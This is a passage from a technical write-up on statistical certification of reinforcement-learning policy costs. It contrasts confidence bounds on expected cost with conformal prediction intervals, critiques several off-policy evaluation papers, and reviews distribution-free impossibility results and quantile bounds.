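| Task | Budget | Training data certified? | Mean cost | Bound on expected cost | Bound on exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | No | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | Yes | 8.1 | 12.9 | 11.7% |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | No | 18.5 | 24.0 | 31.8% |
| CarButton2 | 25 | No | 18.4 | 26.1 | 24.8% |
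| Swimmer | 20 | No | 59.7 | 221.3 | 42.7% |

Each task has five policies from separate training runs. The bound on expected cost is the highest of five bounds, one per policy, each computed from 2,000 new episodes on the assumption that cost is at most 1,000. The bound on exceedance probability pools 100 episodes from each policy, so it applies to a policy picked at random from the five.

PointGoal2 passes the test on expected cost, although its upper bound of 31.8% on the share of episodes over budget implies that about 29% of its recorded episodes went over. Ten of the fifteen tasks pass on expected cost, but only three would pass a rule that at most 5% of episodes may go over budget. Ant has the lowest bound, 0.5%, which is what 500 episodes without a breach give at this confidence level. A policy at that limit would still go over budget about 46 times in 10,000 episodes.

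Haroon and Fleming also tried to certify the mean cost of the training episodes, which is closer to how the benchmark judges policies. With 200 labelled episodes, they certified it on only one task, and in only 5% to 8% of repeated draws of the labelled sample. Costs could be as high as 1,000, which makes their mean much harder to bound than the share of episodes over budget.

Their repeated draws also show how to read an error rate such as δ. On Ant, the method issued a certificate in about 0.4% of 6,000 draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the method issues a wrong certificate across all draws, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Similarly, if a confidence bound is used as a pass-or-fail test and very few of the policies tested are safe, many of those that pass may be unsafe.

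### Choosing a certificate

The right certificate depends on who bears the cost, how often the policy will run and what the rule promises.

| Who bears the cost | How often the policy runs | What the rule promises | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who pays the total bill | Many thousands of times | The long-run average is within budget | Upper confidence bound on expected cost |
| An operator with a contract for m episodes | m times | The average of those m episodes is within budget | Batch prediction bound on the average |
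| One driver or patient | Once | This episode will probably stay within budget | Prediction bound, adapted to the starting state |
| A group of 20 patients | Once for each patient | Probably no more than one patient will go over | Batch prediction bound on a quantile |
| Many people, with one episode each | Indefinitely | At most 5% of episodes go over | Upper confidence bound on the exceedance probability, or a tolerance bound |
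| An insurer who covers the worst losses | Indefinitely | The worst 5% of episodes cost no more than the limit on average | Upper confidence bound on CVaR |
| Anyone who could not survive a single overrun | Any number of times | No episode ever goes over | Proof from known limits on cost, or a budget enforced at every step |

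## Off-policy papers that aim at a policy's value and prove coverage of a single return

Two papers on off-policy evaluation name a start-state value as their target but prove guarantees about individual episodes. Even if those guarantees hold exactly, the intervals may not contain the policy's value, so the guarantees are not enough to certify its expected cost.

### From the value function to a single return

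In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) aim to estimate a target policy's value function V(x), the value of starting in state x, from episodes collected under a behaviour policy. They object that most existing methods don't guarantee accuracy, and that those that give confidence intervals often make them too wide or rely on large samples. They favour conformal prediction because its guarantee holds at any sample size.

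The target changes when they set up the conformal method, which needs pairs of inputs and outputs. The input X is the starting state, and they first say that the output Y corresponds to V(X). But a log does not record V(X). It records one return for each episode. They go on to define the "value" of an episode as the sum of its rewards, and Y is this sum in everything that follows. Their main result is

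P(Y ∈ Ĉ(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Ĉ(X) is the interval, X is a random starting state and Y is the return of one new episode of the target policy from that state. Their other coverage results, for estimated weights and for a different way of building the interval, concern the same Y. The method therefore gives a prediction interval for a single return.

As a prediction method, it has two useful new parts. The first is the weight for a given starting state and return, which is the average likelihood ratio of all episodes with that start and return. If there are finitely many states and returns, an engineer can estimate this weight by averaging over matching episodes in the training data. The second is that the interval can shift up or down, because Foffano and colleagues calibrate its two ends separately, each with half of the error rate. Earlier methods widened the behaviour policy's predicted range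 equally on both sides, so if the target policy earned much more, the interval had to extend further down as well as up.

The experiments simulated a shop with room for 10 items that must decide at each step how many to buy before knowing the demand. The behaviour policy picked a random action 40% of the time and the best action otherwise. The target policies did the same, with random actions between 15% and 65% of the time. Episodes lasted 20 or 40 steps, the coverage target was 90%, and the results are averages over 30 runs with 2,000 test points each. At 20 steps, the symmetric intervals kept their coverage only by growing wider, while the new intervals were shorter and had better coverage. A baseline without a guarantee, which estimates quantiles of the return by weighting and resampling, lost coverage quickly at 40 steps as the difference between the two policies grew.

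The coverage plots most plausibly show how often an interval contains the return of a new episode. Foffano and colleagues describe the intervals in this test as prediction intervals for the cumulative return, and their baseline estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of the return. If those quantiles were accurate, the range between them would contain 90% of single returns, but in a problem like this one it would contain the average return practically every time. The plots are therefore good evidence that the method predicts returns, but they don't show how often its intervals contain V(x).

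The difference matters for policies with rare extreme outcomes. Suppose the log comes from the target policy itself, all episodes begin in one state, and costs replace returns. The simplest version of the method then gives an interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of cost. With ample data, the interval for policy B is 5 to 40, which contains its mean of 19. For policy A, both ends are 10, so the interval contains 98% of single costs, more than the guarantee requires, but not the mean of 29.8.

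### How CP-Gen adds simulated episodes

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers logs that are too small or too unlike the target policy to evaluate it well. It adds simulated episodes from a generative model learned from the log, and offers two methods. CP-Gen aims at the policy's value from a given start state, which a clinician might want when choosing a treatment policy for patients at the same stage of a disease. DR-PPI aims at the policy's value over all starting states.

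CP-Gen begins with an identity. If Ṽ(s) is the simulator's average return under the target policy from state s, then

V(s) = Ṽ(s) + [V(s) − Ṽ(s)].

The engineer can estimate Ṽ(s) as accurately as desired by running the simulator more times. The term in brackets is the simulator's bias, and the engineer needs real episodes to estimate it.

To measure the bias, the engineer fits the simulator to half of the log. For each real episode in the other half, the simulator produces episodes from the same starting state under the behaviour policy. The method subtracts each simulated return G̃ from the real return G, weights the differences to represent the target policy, and takes their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Adding these quantiles to Ṽ(s) gives the endpoints of the final interval.

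Both episodes in a pair come from the behaviour policy, so the weight is based on the product of two likelihood ratios, which can be as large as the square of the largest ratio for one episode. When states are continuous, hardly any two pairs match exactly, so CP-Gen averages the products over pairs whose starting states lie within ε_s of each other and whose differences lie within ε_r.

The first theorem in *PERRY* states that

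P(G − G̃ ∈ band) ≥ 1 − α − (half the average weight error).

The weight error is at most of order n^(−1/2) ε_s^(−3k/2) ε_r^(−3/2) + ε_s + ε_r, where k is the number of state variables. If the distances ε_s and ε_r are small, there are few pairs to average, and if they are large, the average mixes pairs that should have different weights. With the best choice of distances, this bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3k+5)). Halving the bound takes 256 times as much data with one state variable and over 500 million times as much with eight. The actual error may be far below the bound.

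The theorem is about a single difference, but the simulator's bias is the average difference. Mandyam and colleagues first approximate the bias by an average over many pairs, which is reasonable. They then replace that average with a band that contains a single pair's difference with high probability, and conclude that the band "provably covers the unknown bias term". They argue that marginal coverage is sufficient because V(s) is itself an expectation. But marginal coverage limits only how many differences fall outside the band, not how large they are, and a few large ones can move the average outside it.

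The appendix's proof of the theorem bounds the weight error and then cites a proposition by Foffano and colleagues about the return of a single episode, so the appendix does not supply the missing step.

### A simulator that misses the rare cost

Policy A provides a counterexample. Suppose the behaviour and target policies are the same, so every weight is 1, and the simulator has not learned about the rare episodes and always outputs a cost of 10. The difference between a real cost and a simulated one is 0 with probability 0.98 and 990 with probability 0.02. With ample data, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are both 0, so the band contains only 0. Adding it to the simulated average gives an interval containing only 10. The theorem holds, because the band contains 98% of differences, but the interval misses the true mean of 29.8.

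More data makes this failure more common. With one simulated episode for each real one, the nominal 95% interval misses the mean in about 40% of datasets with 100 calibration episodes, 85% of those with 1,000, and over 99.9% of those with 10,000. Two or three costly episodes are often enough to extend the interval to 990 in a small dataset, but in a large one the share of costly episodes is close to 2%, below the 2.5% that the interval excludes at the top.

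*PERRY* assumes the differences have a probability density that is bounded above and stays above some positive minimum. Policy A violates this assumption because it has only two possible costs, but a smoothed version of the example satisfies it. In that version, 97.7% of the differences are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, another 2% between 989.5 and 990.5, and the remaining 0.3% over the whole range. With ample data, CP-Gen's interval then lies between 9.5 and 10.5, while the mean cost is about 31.3.

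A better simulator changes the result unexpectedly. The table shows the intervals that CP-Gen approaches as the data grow, with a single starting state and no change of policy.

| Policy | Simulator | True mean | CP-Gen interval | Contains the mean? | Share of single costs inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always outputs 10 | 29.8 | 10 only | No | 98% |
| A | Exact | 29.8 | 29.8 only | Yes | 0% |
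| B | Always outputs 5 | 19 | 5 to 40 | Yes | 100% |
| B | Exact | 19 | −16 to 54 | Yes | 100% |

With an exact simulator for policy A, the real and simulated costs are equal in about 96% of pairs, and the band is again 0. The interval is now just the true mean, 29.8, which no episode of policy A costs. The theorem guarantees coverage of the difference between a real return and a random simulated one, but the final step adds the band to the simulator's average instead. The resulting interval is therefore not guaranteed to cover either the mean or the next episode's cost.

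### How DR-PPI handles the same case

DR-PPI estimates the average difference directly. Its name combines doubly robust estimation with prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a model's predictions to estimate an average and a smaller set of real observations to correct them. The engineer fits the simulator to one half of the log and computes

V̂ = average of G̃ + average of (wG − G̃₀).

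The first average is over simulated episodes of the target policy, and the second is over the real episodes in the other half of the log. Here w is the likelihood ratio, and G̃₀ is the average simulated return from the same starting state under the target policy. The expected value of wG is the policy's value, and the two simulated terms cancel on average, so errors in the simulator do not bias the estimate. The engineer then swaps the two halves to get a second estimate, averages the two, and uses the normal formula to build a confidence interval.

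For policy A with the simulator that always outputs 10, the estimate is 10 plus the average of C − 10, which equals the average real cost, so the simulator neither helps nor harms the estimate. With 10,000 episodes, the 95% interval is typically about 29.8 ± 2.7.

According to the second theorem in *PERRY*, DR-PPI's coverage reaches at least the nominal level as the numbers of real and simulated episodes grow, even if the simulator is wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee for small samples, where the normal formula can still give policy A a zero-width interval. Mandyam and colleagues also recommend capping the largest weights in some cases, at a level proportional to √n, but their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias.

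According to the paper, DR-PPI and CP-Gen give the same point estimate when all episodes begin in the same state, but their intervals differ as the log grows. For policy B with an exact simulator, the DR-PPI interval shrinks towards 19, while the CP-Gen interval stays at −16 to 54, as a prediction interval would.

### When a prediction interval contains the mean

If the environment and the policy are deterministic, every episode from a given starting state has the same return, which is that state's value. A prediction interval for the return is then also an interval for the value, although its coverage is still an average over starting states. The same is true of CP-Gen if the simulator is also deterministic, because each difference then equals the simulator's bias in that starting state.

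CP-Gen also succeeds when its simulator is exact, no matter how skewed the costs are. The simulator's true bias is then zero. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so the central 95% of differences includes the true bias. But the band is unnecessary if the engineer already knows that the simulator is exact.

When returns are random and the simulator is imperfect, the shape of the distribution decides the matter. A central 95% interval always contains the median m, the middle value of the distribution, and the mean μ cannot be far from it. The median is the point with the smallest average distance to the outcomes, so

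|μ − m| ≤ E|C − m| ≤ E|C − μ| ≤ σ.

The mean and median therefore differ by at most one standard deviation, so an interval that extends at least σ on each side of the median must contain the mean. The ends are 1.96σ from the median for normally distributed costs, but both are at the median for policy A. An interval can also contain the mean without meeting this condition, as policy B's does even though it starts at the median of 5. The same argument applies to the distribution of differences for CP-Gen.

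If the interval does miss, there is a limit on how far away the mean can be. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, states that

P(C ≤ μ − t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

At least 97.5% of costs are at or below the upper end of the interval, so the mean can exceed that end by at most σ√(0.025/0.975), or 0.16σ. For policy A, this limit is 22.2 and the actual gap is 19.8. Adding 0.16σ to the upper end would keep the mean from exceeding it, but σ depends on the same rare episodes that the data may lack.

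### What the *PERRY* experiments measured

Mandyam and colleagues tested their methods on a continuous-state version of the inventory problem, a simulator of sepsis treatment, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, and hospital records of potassium treatment from the MIMIC-IV database. The table gives their 95% intervals for one start-state value in each setting.

| Setting | Start-state value | Interval from Foffano and colleagues' method | CP-Gen interval |
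|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −412.85 | −6040 to 2510 | −4449 to 1082 |
| Sepsis | −0.40 | −1 to 0 | −1.36 to 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | 1990.39 | 1750 to 1940 | 1964 to 2004 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.977 to 1.101 |

All four CP-Gen intervals contain the value. Mandyam and colleagues also count four successes for the older method, but its HalfCheetah interval ends 50 below the true value. They wrongly count a success for another baseline on MIMIC-IV, where its interval runs from −1.28 to 0.92 and the value is 1. That baseline, which resamples the log to estimate the value with a fitted model, also missed in the other three settings. With these corrections, CP-Gen is the only one of the three methods with no misses, so it compares better with the other two than *PERRY* reports.

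These results are consistent with the conditions above. In the inventory setting, the CP-Gen interval is more than 5,500 wide, and the value lies well inside it. HalfCheetah is a deterministic environment, where single returns from a given state vary little and are close to the start-state value. None of the four settings was designed to include rare, extreme returns that the simulator misses.

Repeated runs gave the following coverage rates for intervals with a nominal level of 95%. The HalfCheetah rates come from 25 runs and the others from 50, so observed rates of 92% and 98% are both compatible with a true rate of 95%.

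| Setting | CP-Gen coverage | CP-Gen average length | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 98% | 5,577 | 96% | 1,951 |
| Sepsis | 92% | 1.44 | 96% | 1.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 64.8 | 96% | 292 |
| MIMIC-IV | 94% | 0.21 | 98% | 1.16 |

In the inventory setting, the CP-Gen interval is nearly three times as long as the DR-PPI one, as expected for an interval that reflects the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah, the CP-Gen interval is shorter. DR-PPI multiplies returns of about 2,000 by noisy weights, which adds a lot of variance, while CP-Gen uses the weights only to find quantiles of small differences. A prediction interval can therefore be narrow even when the mean is hard to bound from another policy's log.

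The experiments also support the correction term in DR-PPI. When Mandyam and colleagues pooled real and simulated episodes without it, the intervals from ordinary weighting were much narrower but missed the policy's value in all four settings. On MIMIC-IV, for example, one interval ran from 0.711 to 0.719 when the value was 0.746. DR-PPI's intervals covered the value every time in this comparison, and in the inventory and sepsis settings they were narrower than those from weighting the real episodes alone. In the other two settings, weighting with resampling gave slightly narrower intervals than DR-PPI.

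Both methods depend on accurate action probabilities. In the inventory setting, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When the engineer's probabilities were 0.01 too high for five actions and 0.01 too low for five others, coverage fell to 84% for CP-Gen and 90% for DR-PPI.

### Why the two targets are easy to confuse

The confusion comes partly from vocabulary. Foffano and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a way to derive confidence intervals, and their "value" can mean either one episode's return or the average over all episodes from a state. Gan and colleagues also write that conformal prediction offers confidence intervals, but they clearly define their target as the return from a new test state and call their own intervals prediction intervals.

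The name "off-policy evaluation" adds to the confusion because it usually refers to estimating an average. Steier defines the task as estimating a policy's value, with confidence intervals for that value. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) first describes it as finding "what return a target policy would achieve", which could mean the return of a single episode, and only later specifies that the target is usually an expectation. A reader who sees "conformal off-policy evaluation" in a title can reasonably expect an interval for the policy's value.

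Literature reviews can repeat the ambiguity. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* constructs confidence intervals for a policy's value. Its review of related methods covers other such intervals and then the conformal methods of Taufiq, Foffano, Zhang and their colleagues. It praises the conformal methods for their finite-sample coverage but doesn't mention that they cover individual outcomes.

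Experiments may not reveal the error either. In mild benchmarks, a prediction interval is more than wide enough to contain the mean, so a test that counts how often the interval contains the policy's value will show high coverage. A better test would include a policy with rare, very costly episodes and check the intervals against both the mean and the costs of new episodes.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by separating confidence intervals from prediction intervals at the start. They call their method off-policy prediction and state that its objective differs from that of standard off-policy evaluation, which seeks an interval for the expected value. Even so, in their introduction they call an individual patient's outcome the value under a given initial condition.

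Their simulations also test the opposite mistake, using an interval for the expected return as if it covered a single return. They took two standard methods for bounding an expected return, one based on weighting and one doubly robust, and adapted them to the starting state. With 2,000 observations and a nominal level of 90%, the resulting intervals contained far fewer than 90% of single outcomes. The earlier normal example shows how large such a shortfall can be. With a standard deviation of 10 and 100 past episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would contain the next episode's cost only about 15% of the time.

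## Why the value of a single starting state is hard to bound

Foffano, Mandyam and their colleagues wanted intervals for the value of a starting state, but they proved coverage of single outcomes. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. When starting states are continuous, as when patients are described by exact measurements, no state appears twice in the log. With only one cost per state, we cannot tell how much a second cost from the same state would differ.

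Suppose 60% of logged patients cost 5 and 40% cost 40, with no visible pattern by starting state. Every patient may have a 40% chance of costing 40, in which case every start-state value is 19. Or the starting state may fully determine the cost, with high-cost states so finely mixed among low-cost ones that no pattern shows, in which case every start-state value is either 5 or 40. An interval from 17 to 21 contains every patient's value in the first case and none in the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smooth curve plus noise and a jagged curve without noise, both of which fit the same points. A *distribution-free* method has to allow for both possibilities, because its guarantee holds for every possible distribution of states and costs.

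### Intervals for the median

Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, make this precise for the conditional median m(X), which is the median cost of episodes that begin in state X. Let I(X) be the interval that a method computes from n logged episodes for a new starting state X, and let C be the cost of the new episode. Suppose that for every distribution of states and costs

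P( m(X) ∈ I(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Then, whenever no single starting state has positive probability,

P( C ∈ I(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

A distribution-free confidence interval for the median is therefore also a prediction interval for the outcome at the same level. Both coverage probabilities are averages over logs and starting states.

As worded, the theorem requires only that the joint distribution of starting state and outcome has no point masses, but the proof uses the stronger condition that the distribution of starting states has none. The weaker condition is not enough, because if every episode begins in the same state and costs are continuous, the joint distribution has no point masses, yet an ordinary confidence interval for the median cost still shrinks as more episodes are logged.

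The proof replaces the true distribution with a list of M episodes drawn from it, where M is far larger than n. Each new episode is then picked at random from this list, with replacement. No two episodes on the list share a starting state, so each starting state on the list has only one possible cost, which is also its median cost. The method's guarantee holds for every distribution, including this one, so I(X) contains the new episode's cost with probability at least 1 − α.

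Picking n + 1 episodes from the list *without* replacement is equivalent to drawing them from the true distribution. The two ways of picking differ only when the same episode comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n(n + 1)/(2M). With 1,000 logged episodes and a list of a billion, that is 0.05%. Under the true distribution, I(X) therefore contains the new cost with probability at least

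1 − α − n(n + 1)/(2M).

The method does not depend on M, so we can make M as large as we like, and the last term vanishes.

This limits how narrow the interval can be. If costs from every state are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a 95% distribution-free interval for the start-state median must be at least 39.2 wide on average, no matter how long the log is. In the earlier normal example, 10,000 episodes gave an interval for the overall mean that was only 0.4 wide.

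### From prediction back to the median

Medarametla and Candès also prove a result in the other direction: a prediction interval at level 1 − α/2 contains the conditional median with probability at least 1 − α. A 95% prediction interval is thus a 90% confidence interval for the start-state median. If an interval misses the median, it lies entirely to one side of it and can contain at most half of the outcomes from that state. Writing p for the probability that the interval contains the median, we get

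1 − α/2 ≤ p + (1 − p)/2,

which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − α. This holds even when states repeat, but the method must always return a single interval. A set with a gap in the middle could contain most outcomes on both sides of the median and still miss it.

Simulations by Medarametla and Candès show that the drop from 95% coverage of the outcome to 90% coverage of the median sometimes occurs. They calibrated intervals at the 95% prediction level on 5,000 data points, using four versions of their method. On two of the three test distributions, the intervals contained the median more than 99% of the time. On the third, where the outcome was 0 almost half the time and otherwise close to 1 or −1, depending on the input, they contained it about 90% of the time. Uncalibrated intervals from a fitted model contained it only 84% of the time on that distribution.

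Coverage at some inputs was also far below the average. On one of the distributions with 99% average coverage, the estimated coverage at the worst input was 12% for the best version and zero for another.

### Intervals for the mean

The large-sample argument also applies to means, because if a state has only one possible cost, that cost is its mean. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies outcomes that are 0 or 1, such as whether an episode breaches its budget, where the mean is the probability of a breach from a given starting state. An interval for this probability would be much more informative than a prediction set for the outcome, which is often just {0, 1} when the outcome is noisy. But Barber proves that any distribution-free interval for the probability must contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least as often as the stated confidence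 level.

She also derives the smallest possible average length. If every starting state has the same breach probability t, with t at most one half, and α is below one half, the length is at least

1 − α/(2t) when α < t, and t/(2α) when α ≥ t.

Policy B has a 40% chance of a breach from every starting state. A 95% interval for the breach probability from a single starting state must be at least 94 percentage points wide on average, while an interval for the overall breach probability would be about 6 points wide with 1,000 episodes.

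For policy A, whose breach probability is 2%, the minimum average width is 20 percentage points. The log is consistent with 5% of starting states having a 40% chance of a breach and the rest having none, which also averages 2%. An interval from 0 to 40% would allow for this, and picking the upper end at random between 0 and 40% reduces the average width to 20 points. Barber gives a method that approaches the minimum in large samples when it can estimate the probabilities accurately.

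For costs between a and b, a confidence set might try to escape by leaving gaps. The set {0, 0.5, 1} has no length at all, yet it always contains a 0-or-1 outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out with a bound on total length. If the variance of cost within each state is at least σ², the expected length is at least

2(1 − α) σ² / (b − a).

With policy B's variance of 294 and costs between 0 and 40, this gives 14 at the 95% level. Barber's bound, rescaled to costs of 5 and 40, gives 33.

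All of these bounds describe the best a method can do when costs have a known cap. Without a cap, the interval must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows this by extending the Bahadur–Savage result to start-state means.

### How far this justifies a prediction interval

These theorems are a partial excuse for the off-policy papers. Without assumptions about how costs vary between starting states, no method could have given Foffano and colleagues a narrow interval for every kind of environment. A prediction interval would have been a reasonable choice if they had wanted to bound the median return, because when their 90% prediction set is a single interval, it contains the median return from the starting state with probability at least 80%, averaged over starting states.

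But their target was the mean, and neither a prediction interval nor CP-Gen's interval has to contain it, as the earlier examples with policy A showed. If policy A has the same costs from every state, Barber's minimum of 20 percentage points corresponds to 198 units of cost, while a 95% prediction interval can have zero width. A valid interval for the mean may therefore have to be much *wider* than a prediction interval.

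The theorems so far require coverage only on average over patients, and a guarantee for one particular patient is harder to get. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that if a prediction set must keep its coverage at a given starting state that has zero probability, its expected size there must be at least 1 − α times the whole range of outcomes. With costs between 0 and 40, a 95% set must have an expected size of at least 38. This is because patients extremely close to the given one could have any costs in that range, and a log of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of those patients. The same reasoning applies to an interval for that patient's mean or median cost.

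Comparing two policies for one patient raises a further problem, because nobody observes the same patient under both. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, study the difference between a person's outcomes with and without a treatment. They prove that, under the standard assumptions of causal inference, any distribution-free prediction set for this difference has infinite expected length. Methods that appear to give prediction sets of finite expected length must rely on further assumptions.

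### What repeated states make possible

The value of a single starting state is easy to bound when there are only a few starting states. With ten patient groups, 1,000 episodes in each, and costs between 0 and 40, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each group's mean cost to within 1.7 at 95% confidence. An engineer with an accurate simulator can bound the value of any state in the same way by starting every episode there.

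Lee and Barber study the cases in between. Their effective support size, M, is the number of starting states needed to account for most of the probability. If M is far above n², a log of n episodes will almost never contain the same state twice, and the interval for a start-state mean cannot shrink. If M is far below n², the smallest achievable width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so four times as much data halves the width.

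Surprisingly, this works even when most states never appear in the log. With a million equally common states and 10,000 episodes, at least 99% of the states are missing, but about 50 pairs of episodes share a starting state. Those pairs can test a model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a cost of g for a state whose two logged episodes cost C₁ and C₂. The statistic that Lee and Barber use then simplifies to

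(C₁ − g)(C₂ − g).

If two episodes start from the same state and their costs C₁ and C₂ vary independently, the expected value of (C₁ − g)(C₂ − g) is the squared difference between the state's true mean cost and g. With a single episode, the expected value of (C₁ − g)² also includes the variance of the cost, and we can't separate that variance from the squared difference using the log.

In the patient example with g = 19, the product averages 0 if chance determines the costs and 294 if the starting state does. The squared error of one episode averages 294 in both cases. If the products are small across the repeated states, the model must also be accurate for most of the other starting states. Lee and Barber then put an interval of the same width around every prediction. The interval is valid even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes it wide. Knowing in advance how often each starting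 state occurs does not lower the minimum width.

Recorded actions can help in a similar way. Suppose policy B is again the driving policy that takes the fast route with a known probability of 0.4 from every starting state. If every fast trip in the log cost 40, every slow trip cost 5, and cost is capped, the start-state value must be close to 19 for almost every starting state. The theorems do not apply here because the engineer already knows that chance, not the starting state, determines the route.

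### Smoothness and easier targets

The usual way to get narrow intervals for continuous states is to assume that similar states have similar values. If the mean cost changes no faster than a known rate as the state changes, the interval width can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(2+k)), where k is the number of state variables. Halving the width takes 8 times as much data with one variable and 1,024 times as much with eight. The engineer has to know the rate or a similar limit already, because they cannot confirm it from a log without repeated states. An assumption about shape can also be enough. In Medarametla and Candès's example of tornado damage, the median loss presumably never falls as wind speed rises.

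*Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this approach for policies. It approximates the expected return from each state and action by a weighted sum of smooth functions, such as splines, and adds more functions as the data grow. This yields large-sample confidence intervals for a policy's value. A newer method for the conditional median, which *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) attributes to Cella, avoids such assumptions. Its guarantee is distribution-free and averages over states, so the minimum width applies to it.

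Another option is to estimate the cost over nearby starting states instead of at the exact state. Angelopoulos and colleagues keep each logged episode with a probability that depends on how close its starting state is to the one of interest, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average cost of the episodes they keep. This gives a valid interval for the mean cost over a weighted neighbourhood, with a guarantee that holds at each state separately. Jang and Candès do the same for the median and other quantiles. In their simulations, a large-sample version usually reached its stated coverage once the neighbourhood held the equivalent of about 10 observations, except for extreme quantiles.

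*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) changes the target in a different way, by building distribution-free confidence intervals for calibrated predictions. A calibrated cost prediction equals the average cost of all patients who receive that prediction, and their starting states may differ considerably.

Averages over a neighbourhood or a group can hide the differences that matter to a particular patient. If the starting state determines whether a patient costs 5 or 40, the neighbourhood mean may be 19, even though no patient has that value. The mean of a larger neighbourhood is easier to bound because the neighbourhood contains more episodes. The largest neighbourhood includes every starting state, so its mean is the policy's expected cost. We can bound that cost from the log whether the variation comes from chance or from the starting states.

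## Turning a conformal prediction bound into a quantile bound

A quantile of a policy's whole cost distribution is much easier to bound than the value of one starting state, and an ordinary conformal bound nearly does this. Let U be the 95% conformal upper bound, and let F(U) be the share of future episodes it covers. The coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over datasets, so F(U) may be above or below 95% for the one dataset the engineer has. To turn U into an upper bound on the 95% cost quantile, q(0.95), the engineer must raise it until F(U) is at least 95% in a stated share of datasets, such as 95%.

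### How much coverage varies between datasets

If costs are independent and never tie, F(U) has the same distribution for every policy. F converts each cost into its position in the cost distribution, and these positions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Since U is the k-th smallest of n costs, F(U) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean, k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage of the split conformal rule. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a dataset gives a bound with poor coverage.

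The chance of a poor bound follows from a count. U is below q(0.95) only if at least k of the n costs are below q(0.95), and each cost has a 95% chance of being there. Therefore

P(U ≥ q(0.95)) = P(Bin(n, 0.95) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(n, 0.95) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 95%. With 100 episodes, the usual bound is the 96th smallest cost, and it reaches the quantile with a probability of only 0.56. The 99th smallest cost reaches it with a probability of 0.96.

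| Calibration episodes | Usual 95% bound | Chance that it reaches q(0.95) | Coverage in the worst 5% of datasets | Lowest rank that reaches q(0.95) in 95% of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th smallest cost | 62% | below 85.4% | none |
| 100 | 96th | 56% | below 91.1% | 99th |
| 1,000 | 951st | 52% | below 93.8% | 962nd |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 51% | below 94.6% | 9,537th |

More data brings the coverage closer to 95%, but the chance of falling short stays near one half because the usual rule sets the average coverage to about 95%. The shortfall matters most when calibration sets are small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have only a few expensive data points in some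 regions. The paper proposes a guarantee for the single predictor the engineer will use, instead of one for the average over predictors.

Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows the variation on real data. He calibrated prediction sets for a spam filter on 999 emails at the 95% level and repeated this with eight random splits of the data. The share of misses among 1,000 test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Only part of this spread comes from the calibration set, because the test set of 1,000 emails adds about as much noise.

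If several episodes can have the same cost, U reaches the 95% quantile at least as often as the formula implies, because the chance of a cost strictly below q(0.95) is at most 95%. Under policy A, for example, the 95% quantile is 10 and no episode costs less, so even the usual bound is never below the quantile.

The theory is much older than conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) recounts that Wilks showed in 1941 that the share of a continuous population between two ranked observations has a distribution that depends only on the ranks. Wald extended this to several variables in 1943, and Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. Vovk connected these results to split conformal prediction. In the older literature, "tolerance region" can also mean a region with only marginal coverage, so readers have to check which guarantee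 the author means.

### Three conversions for a policy's own episodes

The exact conversion uses the binomial formula to pick a higher rank. The highest of n costs is below q(0.95) only if all n costs are, which happens with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 episodes and 4.8% for 59, so the engineer needs at least 59 episodes to use the highest cost as a 95% upper confidence bound on the 95% quantile. With 93 episodes, the engineer can use the second-highest cost, and with 181 the fifth-highest.

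These are the smallest samples that can give a valid bound, but a safe policy may still fail with them. Policy A exceeds a budget of 25 in only 2% of episodes, but in about 70% of datasets with 59 episodes, at least one episode costs 1000, which makes the bound 1000. Policy A passes about 70% of the time with 181 episodes and almost always with 1,000. With 1,000 episodes, the bound is the 962nd smallest cost, which is within the budget exactly when at most 38 episodes exceed the budget. The Clopper–Pearson test from earlier certifies a 5% breach limit under the same condition, so the two procedures always agree.

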